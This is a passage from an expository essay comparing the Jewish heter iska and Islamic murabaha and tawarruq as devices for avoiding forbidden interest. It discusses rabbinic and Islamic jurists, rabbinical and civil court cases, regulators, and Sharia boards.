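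Elijah of Vilna, the eighteenth-century scholar known as the Vilna Gaon, could not see why the code allowed this. The manager worked for the investor in the first stage only because he wanted the loan in the second, so his work looked like interest on it, and the Gaon did not think paying him a wage solved the problem. Lenders had the more practical complaint that the debt stayed at 200 however late the manager repaid it. According to Bleich, a later version solved this by going back to the talmudic split into half loan and half deposit, with a yearly return. According to the notes of the Beth Din of America, Mendel adapted that split himself.

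The court's current form is a single paragraph. The recipient acknowledges a sum "for the purpose of transacting business" and agrees to share profits and losses equally. He may instead pay a stated annual percentage, so that he need not prove losses through two trustworthy witnesses and profits by oath. He also acknowledges one dollar for his work, since later law accepts a token wage if the parties fix it at the outset. The drafters avoided the words "loan", "borrower" and "lender". Bleich published a sample that other contracts can adopt by reference. The parties may use an ordinary loan form if they add a clause and change "interest" to "dividend" or "return" throughout, according to the introduction in Sefaria's *Contemporary Halakhic Problems, Vol II, Appendices*.

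Israeli banks go further and use a general heter iska to cover their dealings with customers. Wolf, in *The Prohibition of Ribbit in the Modern World*, objects that earlier jurists permitted many kinds of transaction but never gave blanket permission. He thinks it lets people behave as if the prohibition did not exist. Few customers can know what they have agreed to, although some authorities require the parties to understand the arrangement. Feinstein wrote that the heter iska was no "spell or magic" and that both sides must know about the business. The practice can be loose even between individuals. In a New York case on FindLaw, the buyer of a business came to the closing with a heter iska in Hebrew, which the other party could not read.

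Feinstein also held that a Jew may lend at interest to a corporation without the contract, because no person is bound to repay the debt. The Jerusalem authority Shlomo Zalman Auerbach sharply rejected this view. Wolf points out that even on Feinstein's view, the exemption covers a customer's deposits with the bank but not the interest a customer pays on an overdraft.

### Bleich's defence and the household loan

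Bleich denies that the heter iska is "a subterfuge or legal fiction". He argues that the relationship differs from a loan because the investor bears all or part of any genuine loss, as with a deposit. The demand for witnesses protects the investor against false claims but leaves the manager's right intact. Bleich concedes, however, that Isserlin's rabbi-and-cantor condition is almost impossible to fulfil in practice. The right is therefore of little use to the manager, who can hardly ever prove it.

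Another defence starts from the purpose of the ban. According to Yeshivat Har Etzion's *The Prohibition of Charging Interest*, the Torah objects to interest because it puts the borrower in the lender's power, as in the proverb that "the borrower is the slave of the lender". A heter iska declares the two to be partners, and the borrower pays the fixed sum by choice, since he can keep a true partnership if he is willing to account for his profits and losses. If he really has that choice, the contract does not defeat the purpose of the ban.

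Wolf considers the heter iska an evasion (ha'arama) because nobody would sign one if interest were allowed. He notes that some jurists deny this, and that one could instead defend it as a justified evasion by arguing that charging interest is no longer morally wrong in a modern economy. But that argument would justify almost any device, including ones the Talmud expressly banned, unless those bans stand as separate decrees.

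Authorities disagree most about loans that the borrower does not invest. A family that borrows to buy food, for example, has no venture and no profit to share. Shalom Schwadron, writing around 1900, still allowed a heter iska for such loans. He reasoned that because the contract permits the borrower to invest the money, the lender may demand an oath that it earned nothing, and the borrower pays to avoid swearing. Joseph Saul Nathanson, a nineteenth-century authority, counted some personal loans as business. If a loan kept an indebted teacher in his profession, the lender became a partner in the teacher's livelihood. Nathanson reasoned similarly about a loan that saved a man's home from forced sale, since it prevented a loss and spared him rent. Meir Arak answered that a salary or an avoided loss is not a joint venture, and Bleich finds that most authorities agree with Arak.

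Feinstein limited the heter iska to business ventures as well. Bleich himself writes that its use by someone with no business appears to be "nothing more than a subterfuge", so his defence applies mainly to commercial investment. In *Heter Iska*, a published answer to a reader, the Israeli rabbi Michael Abraham likewise calls the contract a problematic legal fiction when people use it for consumption, but simply the law of partnership when they use it for business. He suspects that jurists tolerate the fiction because they no longer see why banks should not profit from lending.

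Defenders of household use often argue that money is interchangeable. A borrower who spends the loan on food may keep investments he would otherwise have sold, so in effect the loan has financed the investments. This argument works for borrowers who own investments, but Wolf observes that people with an overdraft usually don't. Wolf had heard that Auerbach found an overdraft much more problematic than a positive balance, because a bank invests the money customers leave with it.

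Mortgages raise a further problem because the bank knows the address of the house and can find out what it is worth. Several authorities hold that nobody may demand an oath about facts he already knows, and if the bank cannot demand the oath, it cannot demand payment in place of it. Feinstein suggested an alternative that avoids a loan. The lender buys half of a 20,000 house for 10,000 and rents that half to the occupant for 850 a year, the same as 8.5 percent interest on a 10,000 loan.

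### Spiro v. Fink

The Beth Din of America's *Spiro v. Fink* (2025) shows how the contract works when the money is gone. The court changed the names and some other details before publishing the decision.

In January 2024 Jonathan Spiro gave Eric Fink a cheque for $500,000. Fink deposited it in a brokerage account that held about $1.5 million of his own money, and over the next seven months the account lost more than 75 percent of its value. When Spiro asked for the money back that August, Fink replied that there had been a loss and offered to document it. If the money was a loan, Spiro was owed all of it with interest, but if it was an investment, his share was now worth about $125,000.

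The men had signed two contradictory documents on the same day. One was a promissory note in which Fink, the "Borrower", promised to repay Spiro, the "Lender", with 4 percent annual interest, by 1 January 2025 or within 30 days of a request. The other was an iska that treated the entire sum as a deposit. All profits and losses belonged to Spiro, apart from Fink's fee of 1.5 percent of the capital and 15 percent of the profits. Fink had to prove any loss with two qualified witnesses and swear to any profit figure. He could avoid the oath by returning the capital plus 85 percent of the profits or 4 percent a year, whichever was greater. If the documents conflicted, the iska would prevail. The memo line on the cheque read "Investment/Loan Per Agreement".

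Their conduct didn't settle the matter. Fink sent monthly performance reports, and Spiro answered one of them with "Good stuff." Fink argued that only an investor would care about performance, and that he had no reason to borrow from a friend when his broker would have lent to him. Spiro replied that he had wanted to be sure Fink could repay him, and that borrowing from a friend spared Fink the broker's demands for more collateral in a falling market. Fink had also supplied the form of the promissory note. Shortly before they signed, Spiro had emailed him a link to the Commercial Division Blog's *Heter Iska Enforced as a Note, Not a Partnership Agreement* (2015). Spiro later took the position stated in that title.

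Fink lost the case even though the judges accepted his view of the contract. Rosensweig explains that they applied the clause giving the iska priority and so treated the money as Spiro's investment. Fink then had to prove the loss in the way the iska required. He produced the bank's account statements and offered to bring two bank employees to vouch for them. The judges accepted that a rabbinical court would not normally insist on stricter evidence in a dispute over money, but they held that this contract required two witnesses who were valid under Jewish law and had seen the events themselves. Fink admitted that no such witness had watched him deposit the cheque or make the trades.

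The wording alone did not compel that result, because the iska did not define "qualified witnesses" or say that they needed first-hand knowledge. The judges relied on *Brit Yehudah*, a modern handbook on interest that the contract adopted as its guide, and on what the parties had intended. They found that both men wanted the iska to imitate the note and that the witness clause was meant to make losses extremely hard to prove. If statements from a major bank were enough, the clause would not protect any investor whose money was in a brokerage account. The judges added that they might have relaxed the requirement if they had thought the parties intended something else.

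On 30 December 2025 they ordered Fink to pay $539,945.21, the original $500,000 plus simple interest at 4 percent for the 729 days since the date on the note. Fink had not asked to swear about profits, so the presumed return stood regardless of the account's losses. Fink therefore paid for the loss, although under the contract Spiro owned the investment and bore its risk.

### When a loss becomes impossible to prove

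Rabbinic law forbids an investor to be "near to profit and far from loss". Authorities who permit the heter iska accept that the investor may be very far from loss, but they insist that a loss must remain possible. This requirement is the clearest basis in Jewish law for the real-possibility test. *Brit Yehudah* allows the demand for witnesses because the manager might, however improbably, produce them, and it allows the fixed payment because he might choose to swear. It allows both regardless of how often managers have produced witnesses or sworn.

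What counts as possible is less clear. The manager can choose to bury money in the ground, though it is foolish, or to swear an oath, though it is unpleasant. But he cannot make a stranger know about his business, so David ha-Levi wanted named witnesses to have some knowledge of it. The oath also depends on other people, because a court has to be willing to hear it. A contract can therefore pass the test at drafting and fail later, even if its wording stays the same.

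Rosensweig fears that this has happened. In the past, two witnesses could watch the investor hand over the money, the manager buy a fishing boat with it, and the boat sink. Today the money moves as entries in bank computers, and a share loses value because buyers around the world will no longer pay as much for it, which nobody can witness. If the judges in *Spiro v. Fink* were right to demand eyewitnesses, a manager who trades electronically may have no way to prove a loss. He then carries the whole risk, and the deal is a loan at interest. If they were wrong and witnesses may confirm the bank's records instead, almost any manager with a brokerage account can prove a loss, and the investor does not have the security he wanted.

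The oath has a similar problem. Rabbinical courts have almost entirely stopped administering oaths, partly because swearing falsely is such a grave sin and partly because judges doubt that litigants still fear it. The Beth Din of America's rules excuse its judges from administering them. A manager willing to swear that he earned nothing may find no court that will let him. Yet Rosensweig expects that if courts revived the practice, many managers would gladly swear and pay no return. In February 2026 he left open whether the contract can still both satisfy investors and avoid forbidden interest.

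His argument is strongest for money in financial markets. He acknowledges that witnesses can see at least some of what a borrower does to renovate a building, such as buying materials and paying workers. Fink could perhaps have kept two observers beside him while he traded, but earlier critics of the witness clause had already found it absurd to require that a manager be accompanied day and night. *Chelkat Binyamin*, another modern handbook, draws the opposite conclusion from the same absurdity, arguing that the investor cannot have meant to require constant observers because such a clause would be as unlawful as naming witnesses who live far away. Witnesses who examine the business records should therefore be enough. That is probably the better reading for anyone who wants the contract to be lawful, but on the court's findings, Spiro and Fink had not agreed to that.

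Rosensweig notes that lenders could protect themselves by naming two specific witnesses or by expressly requiring first-hand knowledge. Either change would make a loss still harder to prove and increase the religious doubt. An older proposal by Shiloh Raphael, which Bleich reports, would instead make a loss easier to prove. It replaces the oath with a right for the investor to inspect the manager's books and share in his decisions, which the manager can end by paying a fixed sum. A manager who had earned nothing could open his books instead of paying. Lenders would hesitate to adopt this proposal, perhaps because the investor would give up some certainty.

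### The contract in American courts

American civil courts have mostly enforced the promissory note and disregarded the iska. In *Kirzner v. Plasticware* (2015), the subject of the article that Spiro emailed, a Brooklyn judge described a heter iska as "merely a compliance in form with Hebraic law" that creates no partnership. Spiro's lawyers cited a federal case, *Edelkind v. Fairmont Funding*, for the principle that such agreements "do not alter the clear civil law terms of a note". Ryesky's *Secular Law Enforcement of the Heter 'Iska* finds the same approach in earlier New York decisions. In *Berger v. Moskowitz*, the lenders sued on the iska document itself, and the judge held that the 10 percent was interest even if the defendants chose to call it profit.

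Some of these precedents are weaker than they look. In *Kirzner* the borrowers produced no separate iska, only a note that mentioned one. Ryesky thinks another case, in which a borrower only wrote the words "heter iska" in Hebrew above his signature, might have ended differently if the parties had signed a full contract. But even a full contract may not change the outcome. Mondaq's *The Proof Is in the Note* describes a case in which the judge acknowledged that the iska's terms differed from the note's and enforced the note anyway.

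In *Leibovici v. Rawicki* (1968), a New York court upheld a heter iska whose return exceeded the legal limit on interest. Bleich reads the decision as recognition that a heter iska creates a genuine partnership. Ryesky gives it much less weight because it came from one of the state's lowest courts, which would not let the borrower plead usury because he had promoted the deal himself. Wolf calls a similar American case shocking because the religious ban on interest was supposed to protect borrowers, but the device for complying with it deprived a borrower of the protection of secular law.

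Civil enforcement can also undermine the contract's religious validity. If a court ignores the iska, the manager can't use his right to prove a loss, so Rosensweig doubts that the iska avoids forbidden interest when both parties are relying on such a court. A nineteenth-century code, translated in All Daf's *463. A Promissory Note for Civil Court*, forbids adding a note enforceable in civil court to an oral iska, even if the investor is a pious man whom the manager trusts. Other authorities allow a note as a backup if the iska takes priority over it, as it did for Spiro and Fink. Spiro's email helped persuade the rabbinical judges that Fink knew what he was signing, but it also suggests that Spiro was counting on a civil court to treat the money as a loan.

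A civil court may nevertheless send the parties to a rabbinical one. In *Matter of Weiss v Alliance Equity Group, LLC* (2026), heard in the Supreme Court, New York County, two men had taken $2 million to buy nursing homes and signed both a note and a heter iska. The iska was to be "enforced by a Bais Din only" and named the rabbinical court that would settle disputes. When the lender tried to collect on the note, the judge halted collection and ordered arbitration. She left the rabbinical court to decide whether the iska applied to the alleged default. Ryesky had predicted that judges would probably enforce such a clause if the contract was specific enough. The two men can now argue before rabbis that the money was an investment, but if they claim to have lost it, they will have to meet whatever standard of proof is in the iska they signed.

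## Murabaha: a loan rebuilt as two sales

The heter iska recasts a loan as a partnership, and the first theorists of Islamic banking also hoped to replace lending with partnership. They favoured two classical contracts. In a *mudaraba*, an investor entrusts capital to a manager, the two share any profit, and the investor bears any loss of capital. In a *musharaka*, both sides contribute capital and share the losses. A bank that financed a failing business on these terms would lose money along with its customer.

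Bankers had doubts about this. Taqi Usmani, a Pakistani jurist who has sat on the religious boards of many large Islamic banks, goes through the main ones in *An Introduction to Islamic Finance*: depositors do not want to lose their savings, dishonest customers can hide profits, and other customers fear the tax office will learn what they earn. He thinks careful auditing and a wide spread of investments would solve most of these problems, but most banks chose a contract with a fixed return instead.

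Sami Hamud proposed that contract in a 1976 book based on his doctoral dissertation. El-Gamal (2005) observes in *Limits and Dangers of Shari'a Arbitrage* that Hamud started from ordinary banking and looked for its closest lawful substitute. In classical law, murabaha was only a way of setting a price, and the buyer could pay at once. Hamud made it a substitute for a bank loan by having the customer order the goods first and pay for them later.

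He had a precedent for the order. *Contractual Forms in Islamic Finance Law* (Moghul and Ahmed, 2003) quotes al-Shafi'i on a man who points to some goods and tells another, "Buy this, and I will give you this much profit." Al-Shafi'i accepted the purchase, but the man could still decline to buy the goods if he had reserved an option. Banks wanted more certainty, because a bank that bought a specialised machine for one factory might find no other buyer. According to El-Gamal, a conference of Islamic banks in Dubai adopted a ruling in 1978 that made the customer's promise binding.

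### The contract step by step

Usmani sets out five stages. Applied to the car from the opening example, they run as follows:

1. The customer promises to buy a car from the bank for 21,200, payable in a year, once the bank has acquired it for 20,000.
2. The bank appoints her as its agent to make the purchase.
3. She buys the car from the dealer on the bank's behalf and takes delivery as its agent.
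4. She tells the bank that she has done so and offers to buy the car from it.
5. The bank accepts. Ownership and risk pass to her, and she now owes 21,200.

Usmani prefers that the bank buy the car itself, which makes the second stage unnecessary. Either way, the car belongs to the bank between the third stage and the fifth, even if the customer already has it. She holds it as a trustee, so the bank bears the loss if the car burns through no fault of hers. Usmani calls this risk the only feature that distinguishes murabaha from an interest-based transaction, and he regards the contract as invalid without it.

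His other conditions follow from treating the deal as a sale. The customer must need the money to buy something, so a bank cannot use murabaha to cover her electricity bill, her employees' wages or goods she already owns. The seller must be a third party. If the bank bought the car from her and sold it back, that would be the double sale that medieval jurists argued over. The bank may take a mortgage or a guarantor, but it should not ask her to sign a promissory note before the fifth stage, because until then she owes nothing.

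The binding promise is harder to justify. Usmani acknowledges that the founders of three of the four Sunni schools reportedly considered keeping a promise virtuous but did not let courts enforce it. He sides with jurists who allowed enforcement, some of them only when the other party had spent money relying on the promise. The Islamic Fiqh Academy in Jeddah, a council of jurists from Muslim countries, took a similar view in 1988, but required the promise to be one-sided because binding both parties in advance would mean the bank had sold a car it did not yet own. This is a fine distinction, and in the first stage of murabaha as Usmani describes it, the bank also promises to sell.

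Under the Academy's ruling, a court can make a customer who backs out either buy the goods or pay the bank's actual loss, excluding what the bank could have earned elsewhere. If the bank has to resell the car for 18,500, she owes 1,500. Some banks have claimed more. Moghul and Ahmed cite a contract that let the Faisal Islamic Bank of Egypt recover the whole shortfall including its profit, which for this car would be 2,700. The customer's promise removes most of the risk that nobody will buy the goods, which is an ordinary dealer's main worry. The bank still bears the risk that the car is defective or is damaged while the bank owns it.

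Appointing the customer as agent creates a different problem, because the bank may never see the goods. If the customer buys nothing, or buys something else, the bank has simply handed over cash and is owed a larger sum. In an Australian case reported in Lloyd's Insurance Law Reporter (2022), a financier agreed to fund shipments of grain and pulses through murabaha, but the borrower spent the money on different commodities. The financier's insurers then disputed whether they had to cover the bad debt.

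### Comparison with a 6 percent loan

If the customer pays on the due date, the bank statements for the two arrangements would look the same. The arrangements differ when something goes wrong or the customer changes her plans. The table uses simple interest and assumes the bank follows Usmani's rules.

| Event | Loan of 20,000 at 6 percent | Murabaha at 21,200 |
|---|---|---|
| The customer pays on time | She pays 21,200 | She pays 21,200 |
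| The car burns after the dealer hands it over but before any resale | She owns the car and still owes the debt | The bank loses its 20,000 and she owes nothing |
| She pays six months early | She pays 20,600 | She pays 21,200 unless the bank volunteers a rebate |
| She pays three months late | She pays 21,500 | The bank keeps 21,200, and any penalty goes to charity |
| Interest rates rise to 8 percent after six months | She pays 21,400 if the rate floats and 21,200 if it is fixed | She pays 21,200 |

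Without a penalty, a murabaha customer who pays late is better off than a borrower who does. Usmani says dishonest customers exploit this, and he proposes that the customer pledge in the contract to give a set amount to charity if she defaults without good reason. The amount can be a percentage for each day of delay. The bank may run the charitable fund but may not keep any of the money.

Some scholars would let the bank collect compensation equal to what its depositors earned during the delay. Usmani rejects this, as did the Academy. He points out that banks would in practice treat every late customer as able to pay unless she was bankrupt, so the exemption for poverty would mean little. The compensation would also fail to deter late payment. If the murabaha markup was 15 percent a year and depositors earned 10 percent, a customer could default and get another six months of finance at the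 lower rate. Even so, the Faisal Islamic Bank of Egypt's standard contract claimed compensation based on average profits. Other banks extended the due date in return for a second markup, which Usmani calls "interest pure and simple".

Most jurists, including those of the four Sunni schools, forbid an agreed discount for early payment, so a customer who pays early may still owe the full price. The creditor may offer a discount voluntarily. Moghul and Ahmed, lawyers who advised on such contracts, report that the boards of most Islamic banks formally kept this rule but allowed the same reduction as a "rebate". In some American home finance, the boards let contracts guarantee the rebate on grounds of necessity, because the financier might otherwise have broken local usury laws.

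The fixed price matters most where conventional loans have floating rates. *Impact of interest rate changes on performance of Islamic and conventional banks* found, in Malaysian data from May 1999 to June 2007, that customers moved towards Islamic financing when the conventional lending rate rose and away from it when the rate fell. The fixed price protected those customers from rising rates, although a conventional fixed-rate loan would have done the same.

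### Usmani's defence

Critics object that the bank charges more the longer the customer takes to pay, just as a lender does. Usmani replies that money, unlike goods, has no use except in exchange, and that a dirty 1,000-rupee note is worth as much as a new one. So if someone exchanges 1,000 rupees now for 1,100 later, the extra 100 can only be payment for time. A car has uses and qualities of its own, so its owner may ask whatever a willing buyer will pay. A shopkeeper can charge more for being nearby, being courteous, or giving credit. All four Sunni schools accept a higher price for buying on credit, provided the parties settle on one price when they make the sale.

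In support, Usmani points out that the 1,200 does not grow when a customer defaults and takes longer to pay, as a charge for time would. This is his best argument, because the practice that the Qur'an condemned was increasing the debt when the debtor could not pay. Banks that collect compensation for delay therefore give up the strongest part of their defence. The comparison with the shopkeeper is less persuasive. Banks usually calculate the markup from an interest rate and the length of the credit, with little regard for the car itself, whereas a shopkeeper may treat time as one consideration among many.

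Usmani answers the complaint that banks base their margins on interest rates with a story of two brothers. One sells liquor, which Islamic law forbids. The other sells soft drinks and decides to charge the same profit margin as his brother. His choice of benchmark may be distasteful, but his profit is lawful because he is selling soft drinks. In the same way, Usmani argues, a bank may add a margin to LIBOR, the London interbank rate that most of these banks then used, without charging interest. He assumes that the bank is selling something, which is what critics doubt. He accepts that the benchmark is harmless only if the sale is genuine, and he still wants banks to stop using it.

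Usmani describes murabaha as "only a device to escape from 'interest'" and wants banks to use it as a temporary step, where partnership is impracticable. *Murabaha Sales of Trust and the Money Value of Time* (2019) notes that others defend it as a necessity (*darura*) of modern banking. This defence is weaker than Usmani's because necessity excuses an otherwise wrongful practice only while the need lasts.

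Other defenders say that form determines what religious law permits. According to *A Critical Analysis of the Compliance of Islamic Finance Products*, some of them compare murabaha to halal meat, which differs from forbidden meat only in how the butcher slaughtered the animal. El-Gamal has heard bankers make the same argument about marriage, where a contract separates a virtuous act from a sin. He replies that sexual relations are forbidden unless a contract permits them, whereas commercial dealings are permitted unless they contain something forbidden, such as riba. A marriage contract can therefore make a forbidden act permissible, but calling a deal a sale does not remove any riba it contains.

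### El-Gamal on Shari'a arbitrage

El-Gamal calls designing such contracts "Shari'a arbitrage". Regulatory arbitrage means taking a financial product that a country forbids and rebuilding it in a form that the country's rules allow. In Shari'a arbitrage, the customers impose the prohibition on themselves. Bankers, lawyers and jurists add enough steps to a conventional product to separate the customer from the interest, and devout customers pay for those steps because they will not buy the original.

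His example is a car-finance scheme that HSBC launched in the United Arab Emirates in 2003. HSBC told customers that it would initially fund the scheme with conventional money and set its rates to compete with ordinary car loans. Its religious committee reasoned that a buyer does not have to ask where the seller's money came from. HSBC also saw no particular reason why Islamic finance should cost more or less than a conventional loan.

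El-Gamal argues that two sales can mean paying sales tax and registration fees twice, on top of paying lawyers and jurists. When few banks compete for devout customers, they can pass these costs on. As more banks enter the market, they look for savings, most obviously in the steps that made the deal a trade. His examples are appointing the customer as the bank's agent and, later, the move to tawarruq, in which the customer buys a commodity only to sell it at once for cash. A competitive price is therefore not evidence against him, because he thinks Islamic finance becomes cheaper partly by becoming more like a loan.

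Unlike stricter critics, El-Gamal believes that much of conventional finance does not conflict with Islamic law. He objects that the Islamic finance industry attends to medieval forms and neglects the purpose of the rules. He thinks a family that takes on ruinous debt through a series of approved contracts may be further from the aims of the law than one with a prudent conventional loan.

The banker Saleh Kamel, one of the industry's founders, expressed similar regrets when he accepted the Islamic Development Bank's prize in 1996. He said that Islamic banks had come to prefer a hybrid of loan and investment that "carries most of the characteristics of usurious loans" (quoted in El-Gamal, 2003, *"Interest" and the Paradox of Contemporary Islamic Law and Finance*).

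### How closely Islamic rates follow interest

Economists have tested part of this dispute in Malaysia, where Islamic and conventional banks operate side by side. Chong and Liu (2009), in *Islamic banking*, found that only a negligible portion of Islamic financing there involved strict profit-and-loss sharing. They also found that changes in conventional deposit rates helped predict later changes in Islamic investment deposit rates, and that the two had a stable long-run relationship. Al-Anwar, Muhammad and Iskandar (2014), in *Are deposit and investment accounts in Islamic banks in Malaysia interest-free?*, found that conventional rates influenced Islamic ones, but not the reverse. In monthly data from January 2009 to April 2018, both financing and deposit rates at Malaysian Islamic banks still responded to conventional rates and to the central bank's policy rate.

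The deposit results are the more awkward ones for Islamic banks, because these depositors are supposed to be investors whose return depends on how the bank's ventures perform. Azmat, Azad and colleagues argue that competition makes Islamic banks price their financing like conventional loans, so the return they can pay depositors converges on the conventional deposit rate. Usmani had hoped that Islamic banks would develop their own benchmark. Azmat and colleagues compared one such benchmark, an Islamic interbank rate, with LIBOR and concluded that the dominant Islamic products differ from conventional ones only in their "legal lexicon".

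These findings are consistent with the story of the two brothers. If customers can choose between a murabaha and a loan, competition will pull the prices together even if every bank really buys and sells cars. But the studies undermine the larger claim that Islamic banks had built a different economic system. They are weaker evidence about ownership risk. A bank that bore much of that risk would presumably charge a premium, but Islamic rates could include a steady premium and still rise and fall with interest rates.

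Murabaha's share of the business is harder to establish. Moghul and Ahmed cite a 1996 book that put it at about 75 percent of Islamic banks' assets, and *A Critical Analysis of the Compliance of Islamic Finance Products* cites a 2014 book that put it at over 70 percent. Neither figure is reliable for today, especially since El-Gamal reported in 2005 that Gulf banks were already moving to tawarruq. Still, both suggest that Usmani's temporary step lasted for decades.

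### The American regulator's approval

National banks in the United States may carry on "the business of banking" but may own real estate only for a few purposes, partly to keep them from speculating in land. A bank that bought and resold houses at a profit would therefore seem to be breaking the law. To offer Islamic home finance through its New York branch, the United Bank of Kuwait had to persuade the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks and the federal branches of foreign ones, that it would not really be in the property business.

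The bank first proposed a lease in which it would take legal title to a house the customer had chosen, and she would pay rent calculated to match the principal and interest on a mortgage until she became the owner. The OCC's lawyers approved this in *Interpretive Letter #806* (1997), reasoning that they should look at the transaction's economic substance and not its form. Because the bank held title, some non-profit customers soon faced the kind of cost that El-Gamal describes, in this case taxes on the property that made the arrangement unworkable.

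The bank then asked to offer murabaha, and the OCC's lawyers approved that too, in *Interpretive Letter #867* (1999). The published copy leaves out the bank's name, but El-Gamal identifies it as the United Bank of Kuwait. The bank would buy the house and resell it to the customer at the same meeting, so it would own the property only "for a moment in time". It would never take possession, make repairs or pay the property taxes. The customer would put down at least 25 percent, and the bank would apply its usual credit standards and record the deal as a loan. For equipment and inventory, the customer would inspect the goods as the bank's agent, insure them and indemnify the bank against claims over the purchase.

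The bank also assured the regulator that its risks were "identical to the risks in a conventional mortgage or loan transaction", and the lawyers relied on that assurance. Yet according to Usmani, murabaha is lawful only because the bank bears a risk that a lender does not. The bank obtained its American permission by showing that this risk was absent or negligible.

El-Gamal calls this "dual characterization," meaning one description for jurists and another for regulators, and customers saw both. He reports that the religious boards of American Islamic home financiers warned customers to expect words such as "loan" and "interest" in their documents, and explained that regulators required those words. Customers also received a tax form that let them deduct the markup as mortgage interest.

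Two different descriptions of one deal can both be true. Tax authorities often treat a lease as a loan without the parties having lied, and a bank can hold valid title for a moment while doing something economically equivalent to lending. But both audiences here wanted to know whether the bank could lose money as an owner. It is hard to see how it could when a house is sold twice at one table. The equipment purchases are less clear because some time might pass between the two sales, although the customer's insurance and indemnity would leave the bank with little to lose. A bank that keeps a car on its own premises for three days before reselling it has a much stronger case under the real-possibility test than the bank in letter 867.

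### Symphony Gems

An English case tested what happens when the goods fail to arrive. Moghul and Ahmed describe it as the first in which a Western court ruled on an Islamic financial transaction. In January 2000 the Islamic Investment Company of the Gulf (Bahamas) agreed to finance purchases of precious stones by Symphony Gems, under a contract they labelled a murabaha. The following month Symphony chose a supplier in Hong Kong for a large quantity of rough diamonds, and the financier paid the supplier in full. Symphony did not pay the financier and, when sued, replied that the diamonds had never been delivered.

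Under Usmani's rules that would have been a good defence, because a financier that has received no diamonds has none to resell. The contract left the risk with the financier while it held title. But it also obliged Symphony to pay the full price whether or not either party had received the title or the stones, and it made Symphony responsible for any failure by the supplier. On the same terms, a customer whose car dealer vanished with the bank's 20,000 would still owe the bank 21,200.

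Yahya al-Samaan, an expert in Islamic law, told the court that the contract lacked the essential characteristics of a murabaha. In February 2002, Justice Tomlinson nevertheless enforced the contract as written, because the parties had chosen English law. He rejected the argument about delivery because the contract did not make delivery a condition of payment. Symphony also pointed out that the financier's own charter required it to follow Islamic law. The judge assumed that the contract broke that requirement, but held that it would still stand under the law of the Bahamas, where the financier was registered. Symphony also had to pay damages for late payment, which many contemporary jurists would forbid.

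In this case, the event that was supposed to distinguish a sale from a loan had occurred, and the customer bore the loss. Moghul and Ahmed consider the contract fairly representative of the murabaha deals they had seen in practice. Their view is based on two lawyers' experience, not a survey, but it fits the terms that the American bank described to its regulator.

Borrowers made a more direct argument in a dispute between Shamil Bank of Bahrain and the Beximco group, which the English Court of Appeal decided in 2004. International Finance's *A look into a case settled in 2004* recounts that the borrowers had defaulted on their murabaha agreements and argued that these were disguised loans at interest. The court held that Sharia could not govern a commercial contract in England, even if the parties had said that it should. English judges have therefore treated murabaha much as American judges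 treated the heter iska, enforcing the debt and leaving its religious validity to others. In both English cases the customers objected on religious grounds only after they had failed to pay, so their objections are weak evidence of what they had wanted from the contract.

### Who certifies the contract

If civil courts will not check whether a murabaha is a real sale, that task is left to the bank's Sharia board, a committee of jurists who rule on whether its products comply with Islamic law. Some countries require banks to have one. El-Gamal cites a Kuwaiti law of 2003 under which a bank's Sharia board must have three members and report periodically on compliance. The board usually reads the draft documents before a product is launched, tells the bank what to change, and then issues a *fatwa*, or legal opinion, which the bank can show to customers.

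Moghul and Ahmed found that many of these opinions were very short and gave conclusions about separate parts of a deal, with little reasoning about the whole. This is a serious weakness when a contract has several steps. A promise, an agency, a purchase and a resale may each be valid, but a jurist who examines them one at a time may never ask whether the bank was at risk at any point. Boards also choose among the opinions of earlier jurists, and Moghul and Ahmed complain that boards sometimes search for any authority, however obscure, who supports the result they need. Their example is the binding promise, on which modern jurists adopted a minority view. Its defenders answer that a jurist may follow different schools on different questions.

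The bank normally chooses and pays the members of its Sharia board, so a member who rejects too many products could lose the appointment. El-Gamal objected in 2003 that jurists "on the payrolls" of Islamic banks condemn interest while they profit from its "Islamic twin". According to Moghul and Ahmed, about a dozen people served on nearly every Sharia board in the world that year. A small group of well-known people can resist pressure from any one bank, since each bank needs them more than they need it, but they still share an interest in the industry's growth.

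Usmani's record suggests that scholars paid by banks do not always rule in the banks' favour. He served on many boards and still condemned second markups, compensation for late payment and contracts in which the bank carried no risk, all of which would have made money for the banks. But whether his rules are followed depends on what happens after the board has approved the documents. The bank's staff and the customer have to complete the purchase of the car before the resale, and somebody has to notice if they sign all the papers at once.

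## Tawarruq, sukuk and the attempts to restore substance

Murabaha doesn't provide cash for expenses such as wages or school fees. By 2003 some banks were offering *tawarruq* to customers who needed cash. In tawarruq, the customer buys a commodity on credit and immediately sells it for cash. Governments and companies were also raising money through *sukuk*, investment certificates that usually make payments like a bond's. Few users of either product cared about the goods or buildings named in the contracts. Over the next two decades, several religious bodies tried to make those assets a real part of the transactions again.

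### Organised tawarruq

Suppose a customer wants 10,000 for a year. In organised tawarruq, the bank arranges every step:

1. The bank buys metal from a broker for 10,000.
2. It sells the metal to the customer for 10,600, payable in a year.
3. The customer appoints the bank as his agent to resell it.
4. The bank sells the metal to a second broker for 10,000 in cash and pays the customer that sum, less a fee.

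If the fee is 50, he receives 9,950 and owes 10,600, so he pays about 6.5 percent for the money. With a 6 percent loan, he would have received 10,000 and owed the same amount.

Habil (2010) wrote *Authenticity of Islamic Finance in Light of the Principle of Daman* as general counsel of an Islamic bank in Abu Dhabi. He explains that the two brokers in these deals are affiliated, and one is usually a subsidiary of the other. No metal changes hands, and the brokers only make entries in their books. Banks advertised the speed of the process. *Organised tawarruq in Islamic law* (2007) quotes the National Commercial Bank in Saudi Arabia, which promised to make it "convenient so you can get the proceeds in your account quickly".

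Banks also use the method in reverse to take deposits. A customer with 10,000 buys metal for cash and sells it to the bank for, say, 10,400 payable in a year. The bank then resells the metal for cash. The depositor has a fixed return of 400, which an Islamic profit-sharing account could not guarantee.

### Why an unplanned resale is different

A customer could instead take the metal and look for a buyer himself. Ahmed and Aleshaikh write in *Debate on Tawarruq* that most classical jurists allowed this as long as the original seller stayed out of the second sale. They cite a silk trader who consulted the scholar Hasan al-Basri (d. c. 728). Women who bought silk from the trader on credit usually asked him to resell it for them, since he knew the market. Al-Basri told him to hand over the silk and neither resell it for the buyer nor buy it back, though he could direct her to the market.

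The early jurist Malik considered a cleverer version, in which the seller had a third man present to buy the goods from the customer on the spot and sell them back to the seller. Malik disapproved because the third man was there only to disguise a double sale.

| Arrangement | Who buys the metal from the customer | Cash he receives now | His debt in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan at 6 percent | Nobody, since there is no metal | 10,000 | 10,600 |
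| Double sale | The bank | 10,000 | 10,600 |
| Organised tawarruq | A broker the bank has lined up | 9,950 | 10,600 |
| Unplanned resale | Anyone the customer can find | The market price that day | 10,600 |

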